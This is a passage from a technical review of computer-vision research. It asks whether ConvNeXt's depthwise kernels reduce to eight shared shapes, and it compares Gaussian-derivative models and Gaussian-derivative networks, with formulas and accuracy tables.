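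Kernel 8 has five positive weights, 0.92 in the centre and about 0.15 at each of the four neighbours, so it probably replaces many of the crosses. Only kernels 5 and 6 are broad patterns, one a horizontal derivative and the other a vertical one. Separate off-centre versions are unnecessary because the scale $a$ can be negative. The set contains no diagonal edge and no bar detector.

Lindeberg and colleagues base their mathematical models of the eight kernels on their resemblance to classical vision models. That resemblance is real for the two edge kernels but less informative for the other six, because a narrow Gaussian, a narrow difference of Gaussians and a single weight are nearly identical on a grid of whole pixels. A good match to one doesn't favour it over the others.

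### Training with the eight frozen

Babaiee and colleagues also trained networks from scratch in which each kernel was a fixed copy of one of the eight shapes plus a trainable offset. They left out the scale $a$ because the next pointwise layer can supply it. This is only approximately true in ConvNeXt, which normalises the values across channels between the two layers, but training can adapt to that.

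| Network | Ordinary, with pretraining | Ordinary, without pretraining | Eight frozen kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 80.3% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 82.9% | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 84.9% | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 85.8% | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| HorNet Tiny | – | 82.3% | 81.8% |

During pretraining, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of images before it sees any labels. The ConvNeXt networks with frozen kernels did slightly better than ordinary ones without pretraining. Each figure comes from one run, because repeating ImageNet training was impractical, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise. The eight kernels also came from pretrained networks and may carry some of the benefit of pretraining. At the least, freezing the kernels lowers these networks' accuracy very little.

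It is tempting to set the 82.7% for Tiny against the 0.1% that eight random kernels achieved, but these numbers come from different experiments. In the substitution test, the pointwise layers were trained for the original kernels and could not adjust. In frozen-kernel training, they learn to use whatever the frozen kernels provide. Suppose several channels carry nearly the same map $x$. The pointwise layer then computes

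$$\sum_i p_{ji}\,(w_i*x)=\Big(\sum_i p_{ji}\,w_i\Big)*x$$

and can in effect build new kernels from the frozen ones. With 49 linearly independent random kernels it could build any 7×7 kernel. Eight random shapes plus an offset span only nine dimensions, so they would restrict the network more, though successive layers can still combine them into larger patterns. How accurate such a network would be is a matter for experiment, and the 0.1% gives no indication of it. There is reason to expect much better than chance: as Trockman and colleagues mention, other researchers had already noticed that ConvMixers with frozen 3×3 kernels perform well.

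The gains from the eight are largest on small collections. The table gives results for ConvNeXt Femto after 300 epochs.

| Collection | Training images | Ordinary training | Frozen ImageNet kernels | Eight frozen kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 96.9% | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| STL-10 | 5,000 | 80.4% | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| Pets | 3,680 | 36.3% | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| Flowers | 2,040 | 66.0% | 73.2% | 77.7% |

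The eight kernels also beat ordinary training on pets and flowers in three other sizes of ConvNeXt, by 9 to 33 points. GaborNet's advantage was likewise largest on a small dataset. The flower dataset has 20 training pictures per category, which are few to learn good kernels from. The eight kernels come from networks trained on over a million photographs, so some of the gain is ordinary transfer from ImageNet.

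On pets, the eight kernels' ten-point lead over copied ImageNet kernels seems to come from a better source network. Both sets derive from training on ImageNet, but the copied kernels came from Femto, while the search for the eight used the larger Tiny. In the earlier transfer experiments, Femto reached 67.0% with Tiny's full set of kernels, about the same as with the eight. Reducing Tiny's thousands of kernels to eight therefore seems to have made little difference to accuracy.

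### One per cent of the weights

ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 6,624 depthwise kernels with 49 weights each. These 324,576 weights are about 1.2% of the model's 28 million. Most of the other weights mix channels. Each block has two pointwise layers, one that expands the $C$ channels to $4C$ and one that reduces them back to $C$, so it has $8C^2$ mixing weights and only $49C$ kernel weights.

| Stage | Blocks | Channels | Weights in depthwise kernels | Weights in pointwise layers |
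|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 96 | 14,112 | 221,184 |
| 2 | 3 | 192 | 28,224 | 884,736 |
| 3 | 9 | 384 | 169,344 | 10,616,832 |
| 4 | 3 | 768 | 112,896 | 14,155,776 |

The pointwise layers hold 25.9 million weights, roughly nine tenths of the network. The number of pointwise weights per kernel weight rises with depth, from about 16 in the first stage to 125 in the last. The share of weights that the eight shapes account for is therefore smallest in the deep layers, where the claim of generality is most surprising.

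ConvNeXt also does spatial filtering outside its depthwise kernels. Between stages, standard layers with 2×2 kernels halve the resolution. These layers combine neighbouring positions as well as channels, and they contain about 1.5 million weights, nearly five times as many as the depthwise kernels.

A small share of the weights can still matter a great deal, as the collapse with random kernels shows. But it limits what the transfer experiments say about deep features. A feature is what a unit responds to, and this depends on all the layers before it. In the extreme case in which every channel has the same kernel $w$, the output of a depthwise and pointwise pair is

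$$y_j=\sum_i p_{ji}\,(w*x_i)=w*\Big(\sum_i p_{ji}\,x_i\Big)$$

The output channels then differ only in their mixing weights $p_{ji}$. One output could respond to dog faces and another to car wheels even if the kernel were perfectly general. The hypothesis therefore contradicts Yosinski and colleagues only if one equates kernels with features.

Babaiee and colleagues tried to test how specialised the mixing weights are by freezing copied pointwise layers and training the depthwise kernels around them. Accuracy fell even when the copied layers came from a network trained on the same dataset, dropping from 87.6% to 63.6% on food and from 96.9% to 87.7% on CIFAR-10. Specialisation for a different task can't explain that loss. They suspect that the pointwise layers depend on a particular kernel in each channel, and that training could not recover those kernels. The experiment therefore leaves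 open how specialised the mixing is. Their ResNet-50 results are more informative, because the copied layers included the mixing and the network still kept most of its accuracy.

*Depthwise Convolution is All You Need for Learning Multiple Visual Domains* (2019) compares units of a 26-layer ResNet with labelled visual concepts. In three late layers, the units after depthwise convolutions detected parts and whole objects, while those after pointwise convolutions detected only textures. The depthwise result is compatible with general kernels, since a channel that already responds to faces will still do so after a kernel that nearly copies it. It is less clear why the pointwise units detected only textures, since their outputs are the depthwise layers' inputs.

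## Gaussian-derivative models of the eight kernels

Babaiee and colleagues chose their eight kernels, which contain 392 weights in total, for the accuracy they preserve. Lindeberg and colleagues tried to replace the weights with Gaussian-derivative formulas from scale-space theory, the mathematical theory of how an image changes as it is blurred. Most of the formulas have two adjustable widths. If the formulas work as well as the weights, Gaussian derivatives account for the kernels.

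### A Gaussian for the pixel grid

Most of the eight kernels are so narrow that an ordinary Gaussian sampled at whole pixels is awkward to use. At $\sigma=0.3$, the centre sample is 1.33, the samples add up to 1.34 instead of 1, and their standard deviation is 0.09 instead of 0.3. Dividing by the sum corrects the total but not the width. *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (Lindeberg, 2023) reports that sampled Gaussian derivatives are very accurate above a $\sigma$ of about 1 but unreliable below about 0.75. At $\sigma=0.61$, the width of the blur kernel among the eight, a sampled first derivative underestimates a slope by only 2%. A sampled second derivative at the same width is 9% too high on the function $x^2$ and also responds slightly to uniform brightness.

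Lindeberg and colleagues therefore used the discrete analogue of the Gaussian. In one dimension its weights are

$$T(n;s)=e^{-s}I_n(s),\qquad s=\sigma^2,\qquad I_n(s)=\frac1\pi\int_0^\pi e^{s\cos\theta}\cos(n\theta)\,d\theta$$

where $I_n$ is a modified Bessel function. The formula has a simple interpretation as a random walk. A walker starts at one pixel and takes a random number of steps, $s$ on average (with a Poisson distribution), each to the left or right with equal probability. $T(n;s)$ is the probability of ending $n$ pixels from the start. The weights therefore lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1 and have variance exactly $s$. Two walks in succession make one longer walk, so blurring by $s_1$ and then by $s_2$ is the same as blurring by $s_1+s_2$. At $s=0$ the walker stays put, and the kernel copies its input.

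The discrete Gaussian also solves the diffusion equation on a grid, in which each pixel exchanges brightness with its neighbours:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}(n)=\tfrac12\big[L(n+1)-2L(n)+L(n-1)\big]$$

*Approximation properties relative to continuous scale space for hybrid discretizations* (2024) explains that only this kernel satisfies the grid versions of the assumptions that single out the ordinary Gaussian on a continuous line.

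Applying central differences to the discrete Gaussian gives the derivative filters, using $(-\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$ for the first derivative and $(1,-2,1)$ for the second. These filters compute the exact derivatives of $x$ and $x^2$ at every scale. Lindeberg had already used this construction in his networks that learn sums of Gaussian derivatives.

### Formulas for the eight kernels

In two dimensions the blur is $T(m,n)=T(m;\sigma_x^2)\,T(n;\sigma_y^2)$, with $m$ counting columns and $n$ rows. The four types of model are

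$$\begin{aligned}
h_4(m,n)&=T(m+1,n)-T(m,n)\\
h_5(m,n)&=\tfrac12\big[T(m+1,n)-T(m-1,n)\big]\\
h_7(m,n)&=e(m,n)-\gamma\,(\nabla^2T)(m,n)\\
h_8(m,n)&=T(m,n)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $e$ is 1 at the centre and 0 elsewhere, and $\nabla^2$ adds the four neighbours and subtracts four times the centre. Kernels 1 to 3 apply kernel 4's off-centre difference in the other three directions, and kernel 6 is the vertical version of kernel 5. Kernel 7 sharpens the image by subtracting a blurred second derivative. With the fitted values $\sigma=0.65$ and $\gamma=0.52$, it leaves uniform areas unchanged and nearly doubles the contrast of stripes one pixel wide.

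The table gives the fitted widths for two of the methods, one that matches the spread of the weights and one that minimises the squared error. The last two columns, calculated from the printed weights, show how much of each kernel's energy two approximations explain. One is the model with the spread-matched widths (for kernel 7, the fitted values just given). The other is a single nonzero weight, which copies the channel or shifts it by a pixel, plus a constant.

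| Kernel | Model | Widths $\sigma_x,\sigma_y$, matched spread | Widths, least squares | Energy, model | Energy, single weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difference with the pixel below | 0.64, 0.58 | 0.49, 0.72 | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | Difference with the pixel to the right | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.58, 0.52 | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | Difference with the pixel above | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.48, 0.50 | 83% | 78% |
| 4 | Difference with the pixel to the left | 0.76, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.00 | 82% | 77% |
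| 5 | Horizontal derivative | 1.11, 0.95 | 1.30, 1.00 | 89% | 30% |
| 6 | Vertical derivative | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.98, 1.07 | 91% | 47% |
| 7 | Sharpening | – | 0.68 (both) | 99% | 99% |
| 8 | Blur | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.62, 0.61 | 99% | 86% |

The Gaussian model is clearly better for the two centred derivatives and the blur, and neither better nor worse for kernel 7. The off-centre kernels fit less well because the model's positive and negative lobes must be equal in size. In kernel 1 the main weight is 0.94 and the opposing weight at the centre is −0.23, so a plain shift by one pixel describes it better than a blurred difference. Kernel 2, with weights of 0.85 and −0.46, is closer to a real difference.

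Lindeberg and colleagues found another departure from the ideal by applying the kernels to brightness ramps. An ideal horizontal derivative gives no response to a vertical ramp, but kernel 2's response to a vertical ramp is 29% of its response to a horizontal one. The corresponding figure is 12% for kernel 3 and about 5% or less for kernels 1, 4, 5 and 6.

### Measuring a kernel's width

The simplest way to estimate $\sigma$ is to treat the absolute weights as masses and compute their mean position and covariance:

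$$M=\frac{\sum_p p\,|h(p)|}{\sum_p|h(p)|},\qquad V=\frac{\sum_p p\,p^{\top}|h(p)|}{\sum_p|h(p)|}-MM^{\top}$$

where $p$ is a position on the grid. For a first Gaussian derivative, the variance is $2\sigma^2$ along the direction of differentiation and $\sigma^2$ across it. Kernel 5 has variances of 3.85 and 1.85, close to the predicted ratio of two. For kernels 1 to 4 the mean lies 0.56 to 0.69 pixels from the centre. It would be exactly 0.5 for a difference between two adjacent pixels, so the measure supports the off-centre models but also picks up the unequal lobes.

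The width measure squares distances, so distant weights have a large influence. Kernel 8 has many outer weights, most of them around −0.04, and the measure therefore gives a width of 1.54 pixels even though the peak is visibly narrow. Subtracting a constant background reduces the estimate to 0.83. Lindeberg and colleagues also multiplied the masses by a window in the shape of the ideal kernel, with $\sigma=1$. Matching the kernel and its discrete model under this window gives 0.61.

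They compared four main ways of fitting the widths and replaced the learned kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with each resulting set of models, without retraining.

| Method | How the widths are chosen | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Windowed spread, formulas for continuous Gaussians | 64.0% |
| B | Windowed spread, matched to the discrete models | 65.7% |
| C1 | Least absolute error, separate widths along $x$ and $y$ | 62.7% |
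| C2 | Least absolute error, one width | 61.0% |
| D1 | Least squares, separate widths | 62.3% |
| D2 | Least squares, one width | 63.8% |

A's formulas assume a window as wide as the kernel, but the window was not adjusted to each kernel. B avoids this problem by measuring the kernel and the model in the same way.

D1 allows separate widths, which can only reduce the squared error, yet its accuracy was 1.5 points lower than D2's. The least-squares fits were also limited because Lindeberg and colleagues fixed the amplitude first, scaling each derivative kernel to give the correct response to a ramp. Kernel 5's two outermost columns produce about half of its response to a ramp, compared with about a fifth for its model with the widths from B. The amplitude therefore depended heavily on weights far from the centre, and the fit then gave a width of 1.30 instead of 1.11. Lindeberg and colleagues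 acknowledge that fitting the amplitude along with the widths might have given better results.

### Failing one test and passing the other

Without retraining, the network keeps 76.7% accuracy with the empirical eight kernels, 11 points more than with the best models. Part of that lead may arise because the search used accuracy in this same network, but the models also lose something that affects the network's accuracy. The formulas for kernels 7 and 8 reproduce the originals almost perfectly, so most of the difference probably comes from the six derivative kernels.

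The difference almost disappears when the kernels are frozen and the other weights are trained for 300 epochs. Each figure is the mean of three runs, given with its standard deviation.

| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| All kernels learned | 82.79% ± 0.09 |
| Eight empirical kernels, frozen | 82.70% ± 0.02 |
| Eight models from method B, frozen | 82.55% ± 0.03 |
| Eight models, widths learned | 82.61% ± 0.06 |

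The models' remaining deficit is small but large compared with the variation between runs, so it is probably real.

The same property of the models can explain both results. Suppose all kernels of one type contain the same shape error $\varepsilon$, multiplied by each kernel's own scale $a_i$. The pointwise layer then adds up the errors:

$$\sum_i p_{ji}\,(a_i\varepsilon*x_i)=\varepsilon*\Big(\sum_i p_{ji}\,a_i\,x_i\Big)$$

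Unrelated errors in hundreds of channels would partly cancel. A shared error instead acts as one unwanted filter on the whole weighted sum, so the next block receives input it was not trained on. This happens in every block, so a kernel can look right, and even have 90% of the right energy, while the network makes many more mistakes.

Training can also easily correct a shared, constant error. For example, if every blur is slightly too wide, training can give more weight to the sharpening channels. It can also find a solution that does not depend on the original kernel shapes. Gaussian derivatives are therefore good enough to build a network on, even though they do not match a particular trained network's kernels closely enough to replace them.

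The frozen network still depends partly on trained networks, from which Lindeberg and colleagues took the arrangement of the eight shapes and the other starting weights. The arrangement carries little information, less than two bits per kernel given how often each type occurs, or about 12,000 bits in total. The starting weights may matter more, because they were trained alongside learned kernels. To measure how much the result depends on the learned network, one could assign the types at random in the same proportions and start the other weights from random values.

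### Mostly blurs, and mostly narrow ones

The assignment shows how often a trained network uses each shape.

| Type | Kernels | Share | Mean learned $\sigma_x,\sigma_y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-centre differences (1–4) | 674 | 10% | 0.51–0.54, 0.54–0.55 |
| Horizontal derivative (5) | 154 | 2% | 0.63, 0.68 |
| Vertical derivative (6) | 705 | 11% | 0.66, 0.62 |
| Sharpening (7) | 915 | 14% | 0.59, 0.59 |
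| Blur (8) | 4,176 | 63% | 0.78, 0.82 |

Almost two thirds of the 6,624 kernels are closest to the blur, and with the fitted width this is a very weak blur. For $\sigma=0.61$ we have $s=0.372$, so

$$T(0;s)=e^{-0.372}\,I_0(0.372)\approx0.689\times1.035\approx0.713$$

In two dimensions, the centre pixel receives $0.713^2\approx51\%$ of the weight. Each of the four nearest neighbours receives 9%, and the other pixels share the remaining 12%. A vertical stripe pattern with a period of eight pixels keeps 90% of its contrast, while one that alternates from pixel to pixel keeps 48%. The kernel therefore leaves all but the finest detail almost unchanged.

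Kernel 7 is also dominated by its centre, so 77% of the kernels belong to types that mostly copy their input channel and do very little spatial filtering. A Gaussian of vanishing width would describe a pure copy as well as any other function does, so the high share of well-fitted kernels is due in large part to shapes that hardly distinguish between bases. Types 5 and 6, which make up 13% of the kernels, are stronger evidence for Gaussian derivatives in particular.

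The label "blur" covers a range of widths. In the run with learned widths, each kernel kept its type but could adjust its $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$. PyTorch lacked Bessel functions with the necessary gradients, so this run applied the differences to a sampled Gaussian instead. The blurs ended at a mean width of about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A sampled Gaussian puts 25% of its weight in the centre pixel at $\sigma=0.8$, 98% at $\sigma=0.3$ and only 9% at $\sigma=1.3$, so some channels pass through almost unchanged while others are substantially blurred. Learning the widths raised accuracy by only 0.06 points, which may be noise, so a single width for all the blurs is evidently enough.

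The widths are in pixels of each layer's grid, which becomes coarser with depth. ConvNeXt's first layer reduces the resolution by a factor of four, and each later stage halves it. A blur with $\sigma=0.61$ on the layer's grid therefore has a $\sigma$ of about 2.4 image pixels in the first stage and 20 in the last. The network needs only a narrow range of kernel widths because downsampling provides most of the variation in scale.

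Lindeberg and colleagues see two scales among the eight kernels, a fine one for most and a coarser one for the centred derivatives. They suggest that networks built from Gaussian derivatives should also use two scales. The learned widths give this little support, because training narrowed the derivative kernels from between 0.9 and 1.1 to about 0.65, below the average for the blurs.

### The missing diagonal

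Second derivatives are absent from the eight kernels, but differences between the off-centre kernels can supply some of them. Subtracting the difference with the left neighbour from the difference with the right neighbour gives

$$\big[L(m+1)-L(m)\big]-\big[L(m)-L(m-1)\big]=L(m+1)-2L(m)+L(m-1)$$

which is the second derivative along $x$. The same works along $y$. No such combination gives the mixed derivative $\partial_{xy}$, which a second derivative in a diagonal direction requires. At 45 degrees the steering formula is

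$$\partial_{\varphi\varphi}g=\tfrac12(g_{xx}+g_{yy})+g_{xy}$$

Without the last term, only the circularly symmetric Laplacian remains. For a continuous Gaussian, it has two thirds of the diagonal bar detector's energy but responds equally to both diagonals.

Lindeberg and colleagues propose a mixed derivative as a ninth kernel. It could hardly raise accuracy much in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, because the eight frozen models are already within a quarter of a point of the learned kernels. The network may also be able to obtain the mixed derivative by taking a horizontal derivative in one block and a vertical one in the next, if the nonlinear steps in between do not interfere too much.

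All six derivative kernels line up with the rows and columns of the grid. The covariance terms that would indicate a tilt are at most 0.08 in magnitude, while the variances range from 1.3 to 3.8. Steering explains why two directions can be enough, but any two perpendicular directions would work equally well. The preference for the axes must have another cause, perhaps the square grid or the many horizontal and vertical edges in photographs. The search may also have contributed, because a set of only eight shapes has little room for less common orientations.

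Steering also doesn't explain why the network learned almost five times as many vertical derivatives as horizontal ones. It doesn't strictly require equal numbers, since the pointwise layer can weight a few channels more heavily.

### What the scale-space axioms cover

*Normative theory of visual receptive fields* (2017) starts from the question of how receptive fields "ought to" respond if a vision system is to infer properties of the world from light. In scale-space theory, the answer follows from axioms. Blurring should be linear and treat all positions alike, two successive blurs should equal one larger blur, and more blurring should never create new structure. In one dimension, for example, the number of local maxima and minima must not increase. If blurring must also treat all directions alike, then under some technical conditions only the round Gaussian satisfies the axioms. Its derivatives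 are then the natural way to measure local changes in the blurred image.

The argument concerns the first layer of a vision system, which receives the image. Deeper layers receive maps that earlier layers have filtered and transformed nonlinearly, and training a network to classify does not obviously penalize new structure in those maps. Lindeberg and colleagues acknowledge that the theory had not established a need for Gaussian derivatives in higher layers, and they present their results as experimental support for extending the theory.

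ConvNeXt is an odd place to test the axioms, because the 6,624 modelled depthwise kernels all come after its first layer. The axioms did not predict Gaussian-like shapes in these later layers, so the shapes need a different explanation, such as similar statistics in images and in the maps computed from them.

The axioms also don't specify how many kernels of each type a network should have, their derivative orders, or their widths. The kernels' alignment with the pixel axes even goes against the requirement that no direction is special, although a square grid can satisfy that requirement only approximately. Lindeberg and colleagues took the family of functions from the theory, but chose which members to use based on the eight learned kernels and where to put them based on the trained network.

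## Networks built from Gaussian derivatives in every layer

Fitting formulas to ConvNeXt's kernels measures how well Gaussian derivatives describe kernels a network has already learned. One can also build a network in which every kernel in every layer is a weighted sum of Gaussian derivatives, and training sets only the weights. If this network is less accurate than an ordinary one, the basis probably lacks something the task requires. The learned weights also show how training combines the basis functions when any mixture is allowed.

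### Coefficients in place of pixel weights

In such a layer, the kernel from input channel $i$ to output channel $j$ is

$$w_{ji}(x,y)=\sum_{a+b\le N} c_{ji}^{ab}\;\partial_x^a\,\partial_y^b\,g(x,y;\sigma)$$

All kernels share the same functions and differ only in the coefficients $c_{ji}^{ab}$. Each kernel has six coefficients for $N=2$ and ten for $N=3$, regardless of its size. A free 3×3 kernel has nine weights, so a 3-jet has fewer parameters only when the kernel is larger than that. A kernel that extends three $\sigma$ from its centre covers 7×7 pixels at $\sigma=1$ and 25×25 at $\sigma=4$, which would take 49 and 625 free weights.

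Because convolution is linear, the network can convolve each input channel with the fixed functions and compute the weighted sums in a pointwise layer, without building these kernels. This is similar to training a depthwise network with frozen kernels, except that each channel is convolved with every function instead of just one.

### How many orders a network needs

Jacobsen, van Gemert and colleagues (2016), in *Structured Receptive Fields in CNNs*, built the first networks of this kind considered here. They started from the Taylor expansion. In a blurred image $L$, the brightness at a short distance $h$ from a point $a$ is

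$$L(a+h)\approx L(a)+h\,L'(a)+\frac{h^2}{2}L''(a)+\frac{h^3}{6}L'''(a)+\dots$$

Gaussian derivatives measure exactly these terms, so a basis with infinitely many orders would lose no information. Jacobsen and colleagues stop at order three or four because they hold, following Koenderink and van Doorn, that higher orders add nothing meaningful to human perception. They also want an even and an odd derivative of similar frequency, such as orders two and three, which can work together like a cosine-phase and a sine-phase Gabor function.

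What people can perceive in an image is weak evidence about the maps inside a network, so accuracy is better evidence. Jacobsen and colleagues rebuilt Network in Network, a classifier that alternates spatial and 1×1 convolutions, and trained it on the 100 largest ImageNet categories. One series used $\sigma=1$ throughout, while the other used $\sigma=1,2,4,8$ in the first spatial layer and fewer scales in each later one, ending with $\sigma=1$ alone.

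| Highest order | One scale | Several scales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 61.2% | 67.6% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 4 | 62.9% | 69.0% |

The ordinary Network in Network reached 67.3% accuracy. Adding third derivatives to the 2-jet raised accuracy by about two points, while adding more scales raised it by six. The small drop from order three to order four may be chance, because each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, given the 50 images per category in ImageNet's validation set.

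The best version replaces the 520,000 kernels that the ordinary network learns with weighted sums of 94 fixed functions. The coefficients of these sums still have to be learned, so the total number of parameters falls only from about 8 million to 6.8 million.

Surprisingly, accuracy fell when Jacobsen and colleagues kept the two-step structure but learned the basis functions as well. With a learned basis in the first layer only, accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 68.6% for fixed Gaussian derivatives. With a learned basis in all layers, it was 38.0%, compared with 69.7%. Training could in principle have produced the Gaussian derivatives themselves, so the lower accuracy probably reflects difficulty in training. The fixed functions seem to have made the network easier to train, but this doesn't show that they describe what an ordinary network learns.

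### More benefit with fewer images

The advantage depends strongly on the amount of data. Jacobsen and colleagues trained on 1,000, 100 and 10 ImageNet categories, and added a larger Gaussian network to check whether any advantage came only from having fewer parameters.

| Training images | Ordinary (7.5 million parameters) | Gaussian (6.8 million) | Gaussian (10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 56.8% | 50.1% | 54.0% |
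| 130,000 | 67.3% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 13,000 | 77.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |

The Gaussian network is restricted to smooth kernels from the start, whereas an ordinary network has to learn smoothness from examples. However, the experiment kept about 1,300 pictures per category, so it mainly varied how diverse the pictures were, and the tasks also became easier. A test on a small set of brain scans is closer to a real shortage of data. A three-layer network using a three-dimensional version of the basis recognised Alzheimer's disease with 97.8% accuracy, while the same network with ordinary kernels reached 84.2% and was hard to train.

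On the full ImageNet, the larger Gaussian network was still 2.7 points behind despite having more parameters, whereas ConvNeXt V2 Tiny lost only a quarter of a point with eight frozen models. The two networks differ in many ways, including ConvNeXt's pretrained starting weights, but the choice of scales probably contributed to the larger loss. The smallest $\sigma$ that Jacobsen and colleagues allowed was 1, and most of ConvNeXt's kernels are narrower than that. If their basis was too coarse, a smaller $\sigma$ would remove part of the deficit.

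### The same weights at several sizes

Lindeberg had a different reason for using Gaussian derivatives, namely that one can stretch them by any factor. It is unclear how to enlarge a learned 3×3 kernel by 40%, but for a Gaussian derivative one simply changes $\sigma$. His layers use the sum

$$C_0+C_x\,\sigma L_x+C_y\,\sigma L_y+\tfrac12\left(C_{xx}\,\sigma^2L_{xx}+2C_{xy}\,\sigma^2L_{xy}+C_{yy}\,\sigma^2L_{yy}\right)$$

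where $L$ is the input blurred with width $\sigma$. The factors $\sigma$ and $\sigma^2$ make the weights transferable between scales. Enlarge an image by a factor $S$, and brightness changes $S$ times more slowly, so its first derivatives shrink by $S$. Blurring with $S\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$ makes the factor in front $S$ times larger, and the two effects cancel:

$$S\sigma\,L'_x(Sx,Sy;\,S\sigma)=\sigma\,L_x(x,y;\,\sigma)$$

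Here $L'$ belongs to the enlarged image. The second derivatives behave in the same way, with $S^2$. With the same coefficients, the layer therefore produces an enlarged copy of its original output map. Setting negative values to zero preserves this relation, so the same argument applies to every later layer.

To use this property, Lindeberg runs several copies of the network in parallel, called scale channels. The copies share all their weights but start from different filter widths, such as 0.7, 1, 1.4 and 2 pixels. Within each copy, the width $\sigma$ grows by a constant factor from layer to layer, which replaces the usual reduction in resolution. For each category, the network then takes the largest output among the copies. If an object doubles in size, the copy with twice the starting width gives the same response as the original copy gave at the original size, so the maximum stays the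 same. The invariance is exact only for continuous images, infinitely many copies, and size changes by factors that match the spacing between the copies' starting widths.

A single copy with six layers and 15,864 parameters correctly classified 99.43% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set. Lindeberg then trained eight copies on digits of one size and tested them on digits from half to eight times the base size. When he trained them on the base size, accuracy stayed high from about 0.7 to 5.7 times that size, whereas a single copy did very poorly far from its training size. Training on digits two or four times as large gave similar results. The coarse pixel grid degrades the smallest digits, and the largest no longer fit in the image.

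In *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024) used harder images. They trained on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and on CIFAR-10 at a single size, then tested at sizes from half to double that size. Besides taking the maximum of the copies' outputs, they also used the average, and they randomly dropped some outputs during training so that the network would not rely on one scale.

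| Images | Parameters | Accuracy at training size | Loss at half size | Loss at double size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 146,000 | about 93% | 4–7 points | almost none |
| CIFAR-10 | 430,000 | 85–86% | 8–10 points | 7–9 points |

Shrinking a picture destroys detail, so some loss at half size is unavoidable. The networks generalised across sizes better than three other designs meant to handle changes of scale, both on traffic signs (400 training pictures) and on aerial photographs (225).

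None of this shows that Gaussian derivatives are the right shapes. The argument requires stretchable functions and weights shared across all the stretched copies, and many other families of functions would also work. Jansson and Lindeberg had earlier obtained similar invariance with free kernels by applying one ordinary network to rescaled copies of the image. Perzanowski and Lindeberg acknowledge that their results on shrunken CIFAR-10 pictures are close to those of that earlier network.

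On CIFAR-10, including third derivatives in the basis raised accuracy at the training size and above, but lowered it for smaller images. Perzanowski and Lindeberg attribute the loss to the pixel grid, which distorts higher derivatives more at fine scales. On Fashion-MNIST, third derivatives helped slightly at the training size and made little difference to generalisation.

### Skip connections and the missing Gaussian

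An accuracy of 86% is low for CIFAR-10, and six layers are few by current standards. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, therefore built deeper networks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. In the simplest block, with input $f$ and kernel $w$,

$$y=[f+w*f]_+=[(e+w)*f]_+$$

where $e$ is the kernel that copies its input. If $f$ and $w*f$ both stretch with the image, so does their sum, and the invariance survives.

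Perzanowski and Lindeberg report that adding depth raises accuracy substantially and preserves generalisation across sizes. Besides the earlier datasets, they tested the deeper network on a rescaled version of STL-10, again training at a single size and testing over a fourfold range. A variant with depthwise layers needs fewer parameters and less computation, and its performance is reasonably close to that of the full version.

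The skip connection also changes the set of available kernels. Lindeberg's original sum leaves out the plain Gaussian, because including it would make the output depend on overall brightness. The sum therefore cannot copy or blur a channel, although blurs and near-copies make up 77% of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's kernels. A block with a skip connection can copy by making $w$ small, and with a negative Laplacian in $w$ it sharpens, much like the model of ConvNeXt's seventh kernel. Perzanowski and Lindeberg, who had noted earlier that brightness is mainly a concern in the first layer, also tried putting the Gaussian back into the sum in the higher layers, and this improved accuracy on STL-10. Jacobsen and colleagues, who always included the Gaussian, found that its coefficients were relatively large in the higher layers. A basis of derivatives alone therefore seems too narrow beyond the first layer.

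### What the learned sums look like

A sum of first derivatives is always an edge detector in some direction, by steering. The second-order part has more freedom. After a suitable rotation to perpendicular axes $u$ and $v$, one can write it as

$$\lambda_1\,g_{uu}+\lambda_2\,g_{vv}$$

If one of the two numbers is zero, the result is a bar detector. If they are equal, it is the Laplacian, which detects blobs. If they are equal in size but opposite in sign, it is a cloverleaf with alternating signs. A general kernel also includes an edge detector at some other angle, so most kernels are mixtures, and pure edges, bars and blobs are special cases.

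Perzanowski and Lindeberg show ten kernels from each layer of two networks trained on CIFAR-10. With the 2-jet, several kernels in the lowest layers look very similar to directional derivatives, and one in the fourth layer resembles a Laplacian. Some first-layer kernels concentrate their weight at the centre. In the higher layers, the kernels look less like simple derivatives, and with the 3-jet their shapes become much more complex.

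These pictures are weak evidence that training tends to produce the familiar shapes, since random mixtures contain some too. The sum has five functions, leaving aside the constant. If every direction in their five-dimensional space were equally likely, about 3% of kernels would have more than 90% of their energy in a first derivative, and 0.4% would match the Laplacian that closely. The 2-jet network for CIFAR-10 has about 72,000 kernels, so some 280 would match the Laplacian by chance. Showing that training favors these shapes would require counting them across whole layers.

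The varied kernel shapes are easier to interpret. Even if all of a network's kernels lie in the span of Gaussian derivatives, they need not match the individual named functions. We therefore can't conclude from a basis being sufficient that the network detects edges, bars and blobs separately.

Networks can still learn simpler sums of Gaussian derivatives if training encourages them. In *Frequency learning for structured CNN filters with Gaussian fractional derivatives*, Saldanha, Pintea and colleagues (2021) trained one of Jacobsen's networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that favours a few large coefficients over many moderate ones. The penalty reduced the number of functions in use from nine to two per channel without loss of accuracy. Much of the variety that ordinary training produces may therefore be unnecessary for the task, so the exact shape of a learned sum may not matter much.

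### Learning the scale

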